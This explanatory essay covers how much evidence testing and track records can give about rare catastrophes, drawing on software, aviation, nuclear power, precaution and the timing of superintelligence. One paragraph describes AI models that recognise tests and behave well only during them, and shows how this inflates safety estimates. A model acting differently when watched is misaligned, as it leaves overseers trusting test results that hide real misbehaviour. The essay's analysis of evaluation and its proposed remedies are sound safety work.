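Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that both handle inputs infrequently and can be tested quickly. The flight computer handles ten inputs a second, or 360,000 per flight, and any of them could trigger a failure. A system that handles one input a day has far fewer chances to fail. If testers could try each input in a tenth of a second, they would need only about 16 months to test it against the same target. They would still need a reliable way to tell whether each answer was right.

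### Why fixing bugs doesn't shorten the wait

Developers usually test a program until it fails, fix the bug and continue testing, so they can plot how its reliability improves. If the trend is steady, perhaps they can extrapolate it to levels of reliability too high to test directly.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. In the trend they fitted, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. The flight computer must fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion, and the trend reaches that rate after 23 fixes.

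Testers would have to fix 23 bugs, and each takes about four times as long to find as the one before. The last would appear about once in 107 trillion inputs, so testers running ten inputs a second would wait some 340,000 years for it. For the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. For a slow system that normally receives one input a minute, tested at a thousand times that speed, the wait was still 19 to 66 years.

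The extrapolation also assumes that a trend based on six data points continues far beyond them, and that no repair introduces a new bug. A developer who trusted the trend without finding the last bugs would be relying on both assumptions.

### Why redundant versions don't either

Aircraft designers fit backups in case hardware fails. Testers can measure how often each component fails and, if the failures are independent, multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that all the components fail together.

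Copies of a program share its bugs, so the software equivalent is to have three teams write separate versions and let the majority decide. Suppose that each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same run is about

$$3 \times (10^{-6})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}.$$

With one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Almost all the claimed reliability comes from the assumption of independence, because without it Butler and Finelli could say only that the chance of failure is between zero and about 1 percent per hour.

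John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written programs failed together too often for their failures to be independent. They could detect this because the programs failed fairly often, on about 7 inputs in 10,000. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two of them should fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are more than 300 times as frequent as independence predicts, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably produce none. An experiment therefore cannot confirm independence at the low failure rates that airliners need.

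Butler and Finelli also concluded that no experiment could show whether formal verification or redundant versions make ultra-reliable software more reliable, because the programs being compared would fail too rarely. They thought society had to either accept failure rates that can be measured or stop expecting experiments to demonstrate the rates it wants, and they found neither option appealing.

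### Even odds

In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered what a failure-free run allows anyone to predict. Their result is the hourly version of the formula for the reactor software. After $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $s$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

When $s$ equals $t$, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for ten years without failing has about an even chance of running for another ten. For the chance of failure in the next ten hours to be one in a billion, the system needs to have already run for about 10 billion hours without failing, the same figure that Butler and Finelli reached.

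This calculation assumes that the assessor knows only the length of the run, but engineers reply that they know much more. They have inspected the design, traced every requirement to the code and perhaps proved some of the code correct. The aviation industry's software standard, DO-178C, reflects this view. It requires more thorough reviews and tests for software whose failure would be more serious, without requiring developers to measure a failure rate. That is a sensible way to reduce bugs, but nobody can derive a failure rate of one in a billion from a list of completed reviews.

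Strigini and other researchers later calculated how much prior knowledge could help. Suppose that, before testing, an assessor is 90 percent sure that the software has no dangerous fault. After $t$ failure-free hours, the chance of another $t$ hours without a failure is then at least 97 percent, however often a faulty version would fail. With only 50 percent initial confidence, it is at least 83 percent. The assessor who was 90 percent sure needs about 40 million failure-free hours, instead of a billion, to predict a risk of one in a billion for the next hour.

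This is a strong reason to combine proofs with tests, because a proof, unlike a test run, can make it credible that software has no faults of a certain kind. The 90 percent figure still has to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong, for instance because the specification is mistaken. And a thousand airliners would take about 15 years to fly 40 million hours, so the evidence would arrive long after regulators had to approve the design.

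### How airliners became so reliable

Airliners seem to be a counterexample to this argument. Regulators approve each new type before it carries passengers, based on tests and calculations, and the aircraft then prove about as reliable as calculated.

The accident statistics support part of that claim. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 1.97 billion hours flown by large Western-built jets since 1959. That is about a fifth of the 10 billion hours that Butler and Finelli wanted for one system, so even these jets' combined record is too short to confirm that any single system meets their target.

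The FAA's limit of one in a billion came from allowing fewer than one accident in 10 million hours for all the systems on an aircraft together. Airlines have flown enough hours to check that combined limit. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004), airlines lost 186 jets between 1994 and 2003. Investigators explained 136 of these losses and mainly blamed the aircraft itself for 19. If the unexplained losses had the same mix of causes, the aircraft would be the main cause of about 26 losses in all. Airlines made about 169 million flights in that period. At two hours per flight, the average in 2003, that would be one such loss about every 13 million hours.

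That meets the target, but the comparison is rough. The losses include aircraft damaged beyond repair in accidents that killed no one, and exclude crashes in which a fault contributed but investigators mainly blamed the crew. The individual figures of one in a billion remain unconfirmed, because engineers may have been too optimistic about some parts and too pessimistic about others.

Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, accepts that airliners are extraordinarily reliable but denies that tests and models made them so. Downer argues that manufacturers have refined essentially the same aircraft for almost 70 years, letting the military try out new ideas first, such as composite materials and "fly-by-wire" controls, which pass the pilot's commands through a computer. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical jets for many hours a day, which exposes rare faults, and investigators study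 each accident thoroughly to explain it. Most of the lessons still apply to the next aircraft because it is so similar. Regulators, in effect, look up how reliable the previous aircraft was and check that the changes haven't made the new one less reliable.

A near-disaster in Hawaii shows how specific those lessons can be. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how a Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet in 1988. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. Its designers had divided the metal skin into ten-inch panels, with straps between them to stop cracks from spreading, so they expected any rupture to open only a small flap. They had not foreseen that salt water would seep between badly bonded sheets of aluminium, corrode them and put extra stress on the rivets. No test had combined that bonding flaw, that rivet pattern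 and sea air.

The aviation industry learned from fatal accidents, and Boeing counts 30,434 deaths on board since 1959. By the end of 2003, airlines had lost the early Boeing 707 and 720 at a rate of about 9 per million flights, compared with 0.37 for the 737 models of the 1980s and 1990s. This history fits well with Wildavsky's claim that there is no learning without error, and with his condition that people must be able to recover from the error. A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, and the other aircraft can be grounded or repaired.

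Engineers can fairly object that Downer gives them too little credit. They have to test and model a new wing to decide that it won't make an aircraft less safe. Downer mentions research in which many aviation engineers described Boeing's composite airliner, the 787, as a radical innovation, which suggests that airliner design is less stable than it looks from outside. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995, and airlines had not lost one by the end of 2003. Downer would expect this because the 777 inherited the lessons of earlier jets, while an engineer would expect it because methods of analysis had improved. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the safety record alone.

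### Concorde's single crash

Downer's test case is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew passengers from 1976 to 2003. It needed an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that tilted so the pilots could see the runway. If tests and models were enough, Concorde should have been as safe as any other airliner. It had one fatal accident, near Paris in July 2000, but it flew very little. The Independent reported that each British Airways Concorde averaged 2.33 hours of flying a day, compared with 12.7 for one of the airline's long-serving 777s.

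Downer puts Concorde's total at about 50,000 flights and the 737's over the same period at about 232 million, but both figures look wrong. Boeing's 2004 summary gives Concorde one loss and a loss rate of 11.36 per million flights, which implies about 88,000 flights. British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde* says the airline's own Concordes made just under 50,000 flights, so Downer's total probably leaves out Air France. The losses and loss rates of the older 737 models imply about 100 million flights by the end of 2003, and the newer models would add some more. A total of 232 million would be more than half of all the flights large jets had made by then.

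With the corrected figures, Concorde's loss rate was still about 13 times that of the older 737s, so Downer's comparison still holds. The evidence supports Downer's conclusion but doesn't establish it, because Concorde's rate is based on one crash. An aircraft as safe as those 737s would have had about a 1 in 13 chance of at least one crash in 88,000 flights.

Until its accident in 2000, Concorde had a perfect safety record. By the end of 2003 it had a worse loss rate than any other type that Boeing listed separately. Neither record was a good guide to its safety, because even 88,000 flights without a crash would have been compatible with a rate as high as 34 per million. Minor incidents were more informative. Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor* reports that tyres burst during take-off four times between 1979 and 1981. In the 2000 accident a tyre burst again, and this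 time the debris ruptured a fuel tank.

### Predicted and actual meltdowns

Nuclear engineers also claim very low failure rates, but they have far less experience to check them against. In 2011 the world had about 400 working reactors, of several fundamentally different types. Even reactors of the same type differ, because builders adapt them to local earthquake and flood risks. Downer argues that nuclear regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do.

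The predictions have been optimistic so far. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, which had overlooked burning cable insulation, put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Downer cites two estimates of the actual rate: 1 in 3,000, and a range from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 3,600. By those estimates, meltdowns have been roughly 6 to 15 times as frequent as the study predicted.

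Nuclear analysts reply that this comparison mixes different types of reactor. The 1975 study was about American reactors, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building. Large American power reactors have had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If the predicted rate were exactly right, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would be about 20 percent. The American record is therefore compatible with the prediction, but also with rates several times higher.

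The count also depends on how people classify accidents. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. If the other meltdowns counted are Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, treating Fukushima as one event lowers the world total from five to three. Analysts add that a meltdown need not be a catastrophe, since the containment at Three Mile Island held most of the radioactive material. They also say that operators have improved their plants after each accident.

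These are good reasons not to apply the world average to a particular modern plant. But Downer points out that if Chernobyl is irrelevant to a French reactor because the design is different, then the accident-free years of other designs are irrelevant too. Excluding the accidents while keeping the safe years would make any technology look safer than it is.

Designers of the newest reactors calculate meltdown rates below one in a million per year. Supporting that figure with 95 percent confidence would require running 400 identical reactors for 7,500 years without a meltdown. For now, the figure rests on the calculation alone, and the reasoning behind it could be flawed.

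Showing that a technology is safer than the alternative takes much less evidence than showing that a disaster is almost impossible. Coal plants kill people through air pollution even when they work perfectly, so advocates of cost-benefit comparison can argue that nuclear power is the safer choice even if meltdowns remain as common as they have been.

### When a good record stops predicting

A track record helps to predict the future only while the things that produced it stay the same. The Boeing 737 had one of the longest records in aviation when its latest version, the 737 MAX, entered service in 2017. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Although most of the aircraft resembled earlier 737s, their record could not show whether the new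 software was safe, because they had flown without it.

Downer's account depends on people recognising such changes, and Downer concedes that they cannot do this by following a rule. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer notes that regulators demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification" of an old one, but that they cannot define exactly what a light modification is. The essay is about another 737 MAX, which lost a panel in flight in January 2024, apparently because someone had left out the bolts. Such a simple mistake suggested to Downer that the manufacturer had changed. The older jets' safety record depended partly on how carefully the company built them, and a company can become less careful without changing its designs.

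Even counting accidents can require judgement. Boeing's 2026 summary lists no losses of the 787, although an Air India 787 crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people. Boeing left the crash out because the international group that classifies accidents had not yet determined what kind of accident it was. Investigators may eventually find that the aircraft was not at fault, but anyone who read only the summary would think a 787 had never crashed.

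A record without failures is especially weak evidence of safety when people are looking for weaknesses. SIKE was a candidate for a US encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Its designers submitted it in 2017, and it survived more than four years of expert review. In July 2022, the cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Years of failed attacks had shown that SIKE could resist the approaches people had tried, but they were little evidence that it could resist a new one. SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure, and it never became a standard.

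A record can also mislead when a system behaves differently under test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory tests were repeatable and accurate, but running more of them would not have exposed the deception. Researchers found it by measuring exhaust on the road.

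AI models can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to, and developers have reported signs that some of their models do so. This makes good test results harder to interpret, although it does not show that these models behave worse outside tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real uses. It recognises 95 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves in the rest as it does in real use. In 10,000 tests, it would misbehave 0.5 times on average, so testers would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. The 3/n rule would then put the rate below 3 in 10,000, although the true rate is 10 in 10,000.

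If testers knew that the model recognised 95 percent of tests, they could count the 10,000 tests as 500 and correct the bound, but they usually don't know the percentage. They can make the tests more realistic, look inside the model for signs of recognition or monitor real use. Real use best matches the conditions that matter, but if the misbehaviour could cause a disaster, testers need to find it before it occurs there.

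### Records that only survivors can read

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them. Every civilisation that looks back at its history will find that it has never been wiped out, whether the risk was high or low. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow". They argued that it leads people to underestimate the frequency of events that could have prevented them from existing, such as a huge asteroid impact in the recent past.

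The astronomer Arthur Eddington used a fishing net to illustrate a similar problem. If small fish can escape through the holes, catching only large fish is no evidence about whether the lake contains small ones. Likewise, if nobody would survive a disaster to observe it, observing none seems to be no evidence of safety.

The philosopher John Leslie gave an example that supports the opposite conclusion. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. On this view, survival is evidence about the danger even though only survivors can consider that evidence.

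Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets. On 500 of them, a technology has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone within a century, and on the rest it is harmless. After a century, about 50 of the dangerous planets and all 500 harmless ones still have inhabitants. A survivor who knows these figures, but not which kind of planet they live on, should put the chance that it is a harmless one at 500/550, or 91 percent. That is higher than the original 50 percent, so surviving the century is evidence that the technology is harmless there.

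Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that there is only one Earth, and nobody picked it at random from a collection of planets. People have long disagreed about how to treat their own existence as evidence, including whether to reason as if Earth had been picked this way, and observing more safe years will not resolve that disagreement.

The dispute has limited practical importance. It does not affect the records of airliners or reactors, because crashes and meltdowns leave plenty of people alive to record them. Scientists can sometimes avoid it by using evidence from elsewhere, such as craters on the Moon, where an impact would not have killed their ancestors. And even if a record counts in full, it may be too short to show much. Assuming a constant risk, eighty years without a global nuclear war would only put the annual chance of one below about 1 in 27.

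### What would settle it

Testing can show that a disaster is extremely rare only if people can gain enough relevant experience with the technology before a failure does unacceptable damage. The third column below gives the most that each record could have demonstrated, under the 3/n rule, if it had contained no failures. The reactor figure rests on the assumption that the estimate of 1 in 3,000 counts five meltdowns by 2011, and it adds ten years of operation by 400 reactors.

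| Technology | Experience | Upper bound if nothing had failed | Target or prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial jets, one type of system failure | 1.97 billion hours | 1.5 per billion hours | 1 per billion hours |
| Concorde, all system failures | 88,000 flights | 34 per million flights | About 0.35 per million flights of 3.5 hours |
| Power reactors, core meltdown | About 19,000 reactor-years | 1 in 6,300 per year | 1 in 20,000 per year in the 1975 study |

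Evidence that a new technology rarely fails accumulates fastest when its makers build many nearly identical units and use them heavily. That would favour small reactors that a factory produces by the thousand over a few large ones, each adapted to its site. But the small reactors could also share a flaw, and if operators discovered it too late, the harm would be greater because every reactor would be affected.

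Failures must also be survivable, for the operators and for everybody else. Airlines can learn from a crash because the loss of one aircraft does not bring down the others. Frequent, harmless failures help still more because they serve as warnings, such as when a tyre bursts but the debris misses the fuel tank. If experience showed that one burst in 20 caused a fire, engineers could estimate the danger from dozens of bursts instead of waiting for several crashes. They would have to check that the harmless bursts resembled the dangerous ones, but they could do this much sooner than they could confirm a failure rate of one in a billion.

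A reactor built in small numbers, or a machine whose first failure could kill millions, will not produce this kind of record. People can still try to limit the damage. Downer recommends that nuclear regulators study the consequences of large accidents as well as their probability, and reconsider putting several reactors on one site. When Fukushima's reactors melted down, the US regulator's fallout models covered only 50 miles. Better models and evacuation plans would be useful whether the true chance of a meltdown was 1 in 3,000 or 1 in a million.

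## When waiting for more evidence is worth its cost

Better evidence about a technology takes time, and meanwhile people go on dying of whatever the technology would have prevented. A cost-benefit analyst who compares only adopting the technology with rejecting it overlooks the option of deciding later, after learning more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to value that option. Arrow and Fisher were thinking of wild land, which a developer can build on later but can't restore once it is built over.

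### The value of keeping an option open

Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of being sound and bringing a gain of 10 in each of two periods. It also has a 10 percent chance of being harmful and causing an irreversible loss of 100.

| Decision | Result if sound | Result if harmful | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and adopt only if it is sound | 10 | 0 | 9 |
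| Wait, learn nothing, and adopt anyway | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adopting the technology now is better than refusing it, but waiting to learn whether it is safe is slightly better still. Waiting gives up an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10. If nobody learns anything during the delay, waiting gives up the 9 without reducing the expected loss.

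Under cost-benefit comparison, this technology would be allowed if the probability of harm is below 20/120, or about 17 percent. But adopting it now is better than waiting to find out whether it is harmful only if that probability is below 10/110, or about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, adopting now is better than never adopting, but waiting is better still.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) defines option value as how much the prospect of learning adds to the value of waiting. Someone who expected to learn nothing would not adopt in the second period, because the expected result is −1, so waiting would be worth 0 to them. The prospect of learning the truth raises the value of waiting to 9, so the option value is 9. Analysts miss it when they replace the uncertain future with its average, as Fisher admits he has done himself.

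Adopting now can be better than waiting even when the option value is large. If the sound version brought 12 per period instead of 10, adopting now would be worth 11.6 and waiting for the truth 10.8, even though the option value would rise to 10. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected another economist who had confused option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of waiting, which can be. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's reminder that people should sometimes go ahead with an irreversible action.

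The case for waiting is also weaker if the research might fail. If a study has a probability $q$ of revealing the truth and otherwise reveals nothing, waiting is worth $9q$, which exceeds 8 only if $q$ is above 89 percent. A regulator would therefore be wrong to delay this technology for a study with an even chance of settling the matter, even though the study would be informative and the possible harm is permanent.

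Now suppose that people could stop the harm after a loss of 10. Adopting now would be worth

$$0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 10 = 17,$$

nearly twice as much as waiting. The technology is as likely to be harmful as before, but people can now find that out by using it. This is Wildavsky's case for trial and error, together with his condition that people must be able to recover from the error.

People seem to understand the basic idea without the algebra. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) tested Henry's prediction that people who expect more information before their next choice will commit themselves less now. The experiment strongly supported the prediction.

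### When only adoption brings the evidence

In the cases discussed so far, information arrives whether or not anyone adopts the technology, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. For example, biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting down the forest. But an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. When the information can come only from development, the case for some development is stronger.

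How much stronger depends on how small the trial can be. Suppose that introducing the technology to 1 percent of the population in the first period would reveal the truth, and that the gains and losses are 1 percent of their full size. The expected result is

$$0.9 \times (0.1 + 10) - 0.1 \times 1 = 8.99,$$

almost as good as learning the truth for free. But if the technology could spread by itself, as a living organism might, even a small trial could cause the full loss of 100. The expected result would then be −0.91, and adopting everywhere at once would be better than a trial. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, uses the release of genetically modified organisms to illustrate how the usual argument for holding back can fail when only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

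Delay makes the most sense when researchers can study a technology's dangers without releasing it. Small trials suit technologies whose harms stay local. When the harm could spread and only release would reveal it, option value is of little help, and the decision depends on how probable and how bad the harm is.

Irreversibility can also count against delay. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that both the benefits and the costs of a decision may be irreversible. A society that refuses a new treatment this year can still adopt it next year, but that won't help patients who die in the meantime.

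### Weak and strong precaution

Regulators often have no probabilities to put into such a calculation. The precautionary principle is supposed to guide them when they suspect a danger but can't prove it. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, connect the principle with option value by asking when irreversibility and the prospect of learning make early precautions efficient. Many of its supporters had the simpler motive that regulators had waited too long for scientific proof in the past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, which regulators left alone until it was too late to prevent a great deal of disease.

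Governments adopted the weak form of the precautionary principle at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, when they declared that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to delay cost-effective measures. Under the declaration, people who want to restrict a technology still have to give evidence of a threat, though not proof, and its makers don't have to prove anything.

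The strong form of the precautionary principle requires whoever wants to carry out an activity to show that it is safe, instead of leaving the public to show that it is dangerous. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on this at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that the strong form isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

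In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify regulation, much as a small chance of fire justifies buying insurance. He objects to the strong form of the precautionary principle, which he thinks gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, it forbids approving a new drug that might harm patients, but it also forbids withholding the drug, because nobody can prove that withholding it won't harm patients.

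Sunstein argues that many people still find guidance in the precautionary principle because they see only some of the risks. People mind losses more than they value equal gains, so the side effects of a new drug trouble them more than the cures they forgo. They tend to believe that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and overlook others, such as heat waves. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is, and they forget that regulation has side effects of its own. Sunstein wants regulators to look at the risks on all sides, without assigning the burden of proof to either side in advance.

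*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends putting the burden of proof on firms because this makes them research the dangers of their products. This is a good reason when the firm can do the research more cheaply than anybody else, as drug companies usually can. But it doesn't answer Sunstein's objection, because somebody still has to decide how much evidence the firm must produce, and too high a standard will keep useful products from people who need them.

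### Replies to the charge of paralysis

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower principle in 2006. It uses a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Maximin is absurd as a general rule. Given a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5, it selects the former, however unlikely the 5 may be. Gardiner would therefore apply it only under four conditions:

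- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- People care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could turn out unacceptably.
- Those outcomes are realistic threats and not mere fantasies.

The rule avoids paralysis because it applies only when one option has a tolerable worst case. People who call for precaution must show that the threat is realistic and that society can do without the extra gains, but they don't have to say how probable the threat is. Buying insurance fits these conditions well, but a drug for pancreatic cancer doesn't, because the patients care a great deal about the gain and have no tolerable alternative.

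*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, doubts that one rule can capture what people mean by precaution. It instead describes a handful of practices from navigation that it considers closer to people's intuitions. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a less extreme approach, which gives the worst case extra weight but still counts other outcomes. Its argument rests on a dislike of risk rather than of unknown probabilities, so it could still apply after scientists had estimated those probabilities.

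People who agree to be cautious can still reach opposite recommendations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying for unknown reasons. Adding a chemical might save it, but would harm animals that drink from it. The lake might also recover without help, or die in any case. If losing the lake counts as −12 and adding the chemical as −5, the worst result of adding it is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so doing nothing is better under maximin. But if people want to minimise the most they could regret their choice, they should add the chemical. Adding it needlessly would leave them 5 worse off than doing nothing, while failing to add it when it would have worked would leave them 7 worse off than adding it. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice.

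In 2014 the philosopher Daniel Steel answered Sunstein by requiring consistency, meaning that regulators must apply the same version of the precautionary principle to the precaution as to the technology. Suppose they want to ban an insecticide because some evidence suggests it could cause widespread disease. If equally good evidence suggests that a ban would let mosquitoes spread malaria, that version of the principle can't justify the ban. The regulators could require stronger evidence and see whether one of the two dangers still qualifies. Or they could try a narrower precaution, such as banning the insecticide on crops but allowing it indoors. Among precautions that pass, Steel would choose the one with the lowest cost.

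Steel requires the same standard of evidence for rejecting a technology as for rejecting a precaution against it. This is the best answer to the objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis, and it comes close to what Sunstein wants, since regulators have to look at the risks of both. Regulators must still decide how much evidence and how much harm should trigger the principle.

### The argument from ruin

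In 2014, Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and four colleagues argued for reserving strong precaution for "ruin", their term for a loss from which people cannot recover. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works only when people can absorb their losses and try again.

If each of a series of technologies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity, each one may look like a good bet. The chance of surviving 10,000 of them is

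$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

A gambler who keeps accepting a small chance of ruin will eventually meet it, however good the odds are each time.

Taleb and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes something that could cause irreversible harm worldwide. They would leave local risks to ordinary risk management, including nuclear power on a small enough scale, because a meltdown contaminates a region rather than the planet. They would apply the stricter rule to genetically modified crops, which they fear could spread and damage ecosystems everywhere. Many biologists reject that fear, and the argument from ruin can't settle the disagreement, because it addresses how to respond to a possible ruin, not which technologies could cause one.

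The arithmetic also depends on the risk staying the same each time. If the first technology has a 1 percent chance of causing ruin and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total can never exceed 2 percent. Doing without a technology can also lead to ruin. A society that refuses to develop asteroid defences for fear of their misuse remains exposed to asteroids every year. If a new technology would remove a continuing risk of ruin, the way that risk adds up over the years is a reason to adopt the technology at some point.

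### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies that reasoning to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. He compares the decision to develop it to a patient's decision about whether to have risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could develop treatments for ageing and disease that would save most of them.

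Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

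or when $x$ is below 97 percent.

That figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be $1 - 40/60$, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67 percent. Someone who doubts that any technology will stop ageing should find the argument much weaker, although even 33 percent is far more than regulators would allow for anything else.

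Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should accept a 97 percent risk. In an online discussion of the paper, he said that the calculation shows only what would increase life expectancy and leaves out much that matters. It doesn't account for the possibility that extra years are worth less to people who already have many. Hardly anyone, for example, would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. It also leaves out choices other than launching now or never.

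### How long to wait

If researchers can make superintelligence safer, a delay reduces the risk of disaster but lets more people die before the launch. Let $P$ be the current probability of disaster at launch, $k$ the yearly rate at which it declines, and $m$ the yearly death rate from everything else. For someone alive today, the chance of surviving until the launch and then through it is

$$e^{-mt}\,\bigl(1 - P(t)\bigr),$$

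where $t$ is the delay in years. This chance rises with further delay as long as

$$\frac{kP}{1-P} > m.$$

The left side is the proportional gain in safety from waiting, and the right side is the proportional loss from deaths during the wait. Waiting is no longer worthwhile once $P$ falls to $m/(m+k)$.

A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to $m$ = 2.5 percent. Suppose that the risk of disaster is now 50 percent and declines by 10 percent a year, so that it halves about every seven years. Delay is worthwhile until the risk falls to 20 percent, which takes about nine years. Bostrom's own formula, which also includes the years people live before the launch, puts the threshold at 19.4 percent.

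If the risk fell by only 1 percent a year, delay would be worthwhile only while the risk was above 71 percent, so at 50 percent it would be best to launch at once. If the risk halved every eight months, a delay of about three years would be enough. The optimal delay is longest when the risk falls at an intermediate rate, especially if the initial risk is very high.

According to Bostrom, caring less about the distant future usually favours a later launch, because the extra centuries count for less. Expecting life to be much better after the launch favours an earlier one. The best date also depends on a person's chance of dying. If the risk from launching falls by 10 percent a year, somebody with a 10 percent chance of dying each year stops gaining from delay when that risk reaches 50 percent, while somebody with a 0.5 percent chance gains until it falls to about 5 percent. Bostrom argues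 that giving priority to the worst off would bring the date forward, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long.

He also expects safety research to progress rapidly for some months once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them, instead of having to work on weaker ones. After that, he expects diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach that capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

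Tests during such a pause could provide option value, because developers could launch early after good results and wait after bad ones, which is better than fixing a date in advance. If developers would launch whatever the results, the tests have no option value. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20 percent risk of disaster passes a test 80 percent of the time, and one with a 95 percent risk passes 5 percent of the time. Such tests detect very dangerous systems but hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

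This plan is nearly the opposite of Westover's proposal to start slowing development now. Bostrom fears that an early pause would push development underground or into military programmes, or become permanent. He also warns that progress in chips and algorithms might continue during a pause and cause a dangerous leap afterwards. His calculations can't show which plan is better, because he assumes that somebody controls the launch date. He says they don't support any particular policy.

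### Whose lives count

Bostrom's calculations cover only people alive now. They take a person-affecting view, in which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists. On an impersonal view, extinction would also be terrible because it would prevent all future generations. Bostrom leaves that view for later work, though he notes that he showed in 2003 how it could justify even very long delays.

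The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this restriction reckless. He fears that policymakers will read Bostrom's results as advice, even though Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first, since the one about future people may come too late. He also thinks that most people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which Häggström thinks should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

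The complaint about consent is fair, since surgeons don't operate just because it would raise the patient's life expectancy. The complaint about publishing is weaker, because philosophers routinely work out what a view implies without endorsing it, and the paper's subtitle mentions "existing people". But the abstract compares superintelligence with surgery in general terms, so a reader could easily take the comparison as a conclusion about what society should do.

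Participants in the online discussion argued that people alive now want their children to have children and humanity to continue after their own deaths, so an analysis of their interests should include those wishes. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view might be one of several moral views that share influence over a decision in a "moral parliament". He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That may be true, but a government that spends little on future generations can still be unwilling to risk their never existing.

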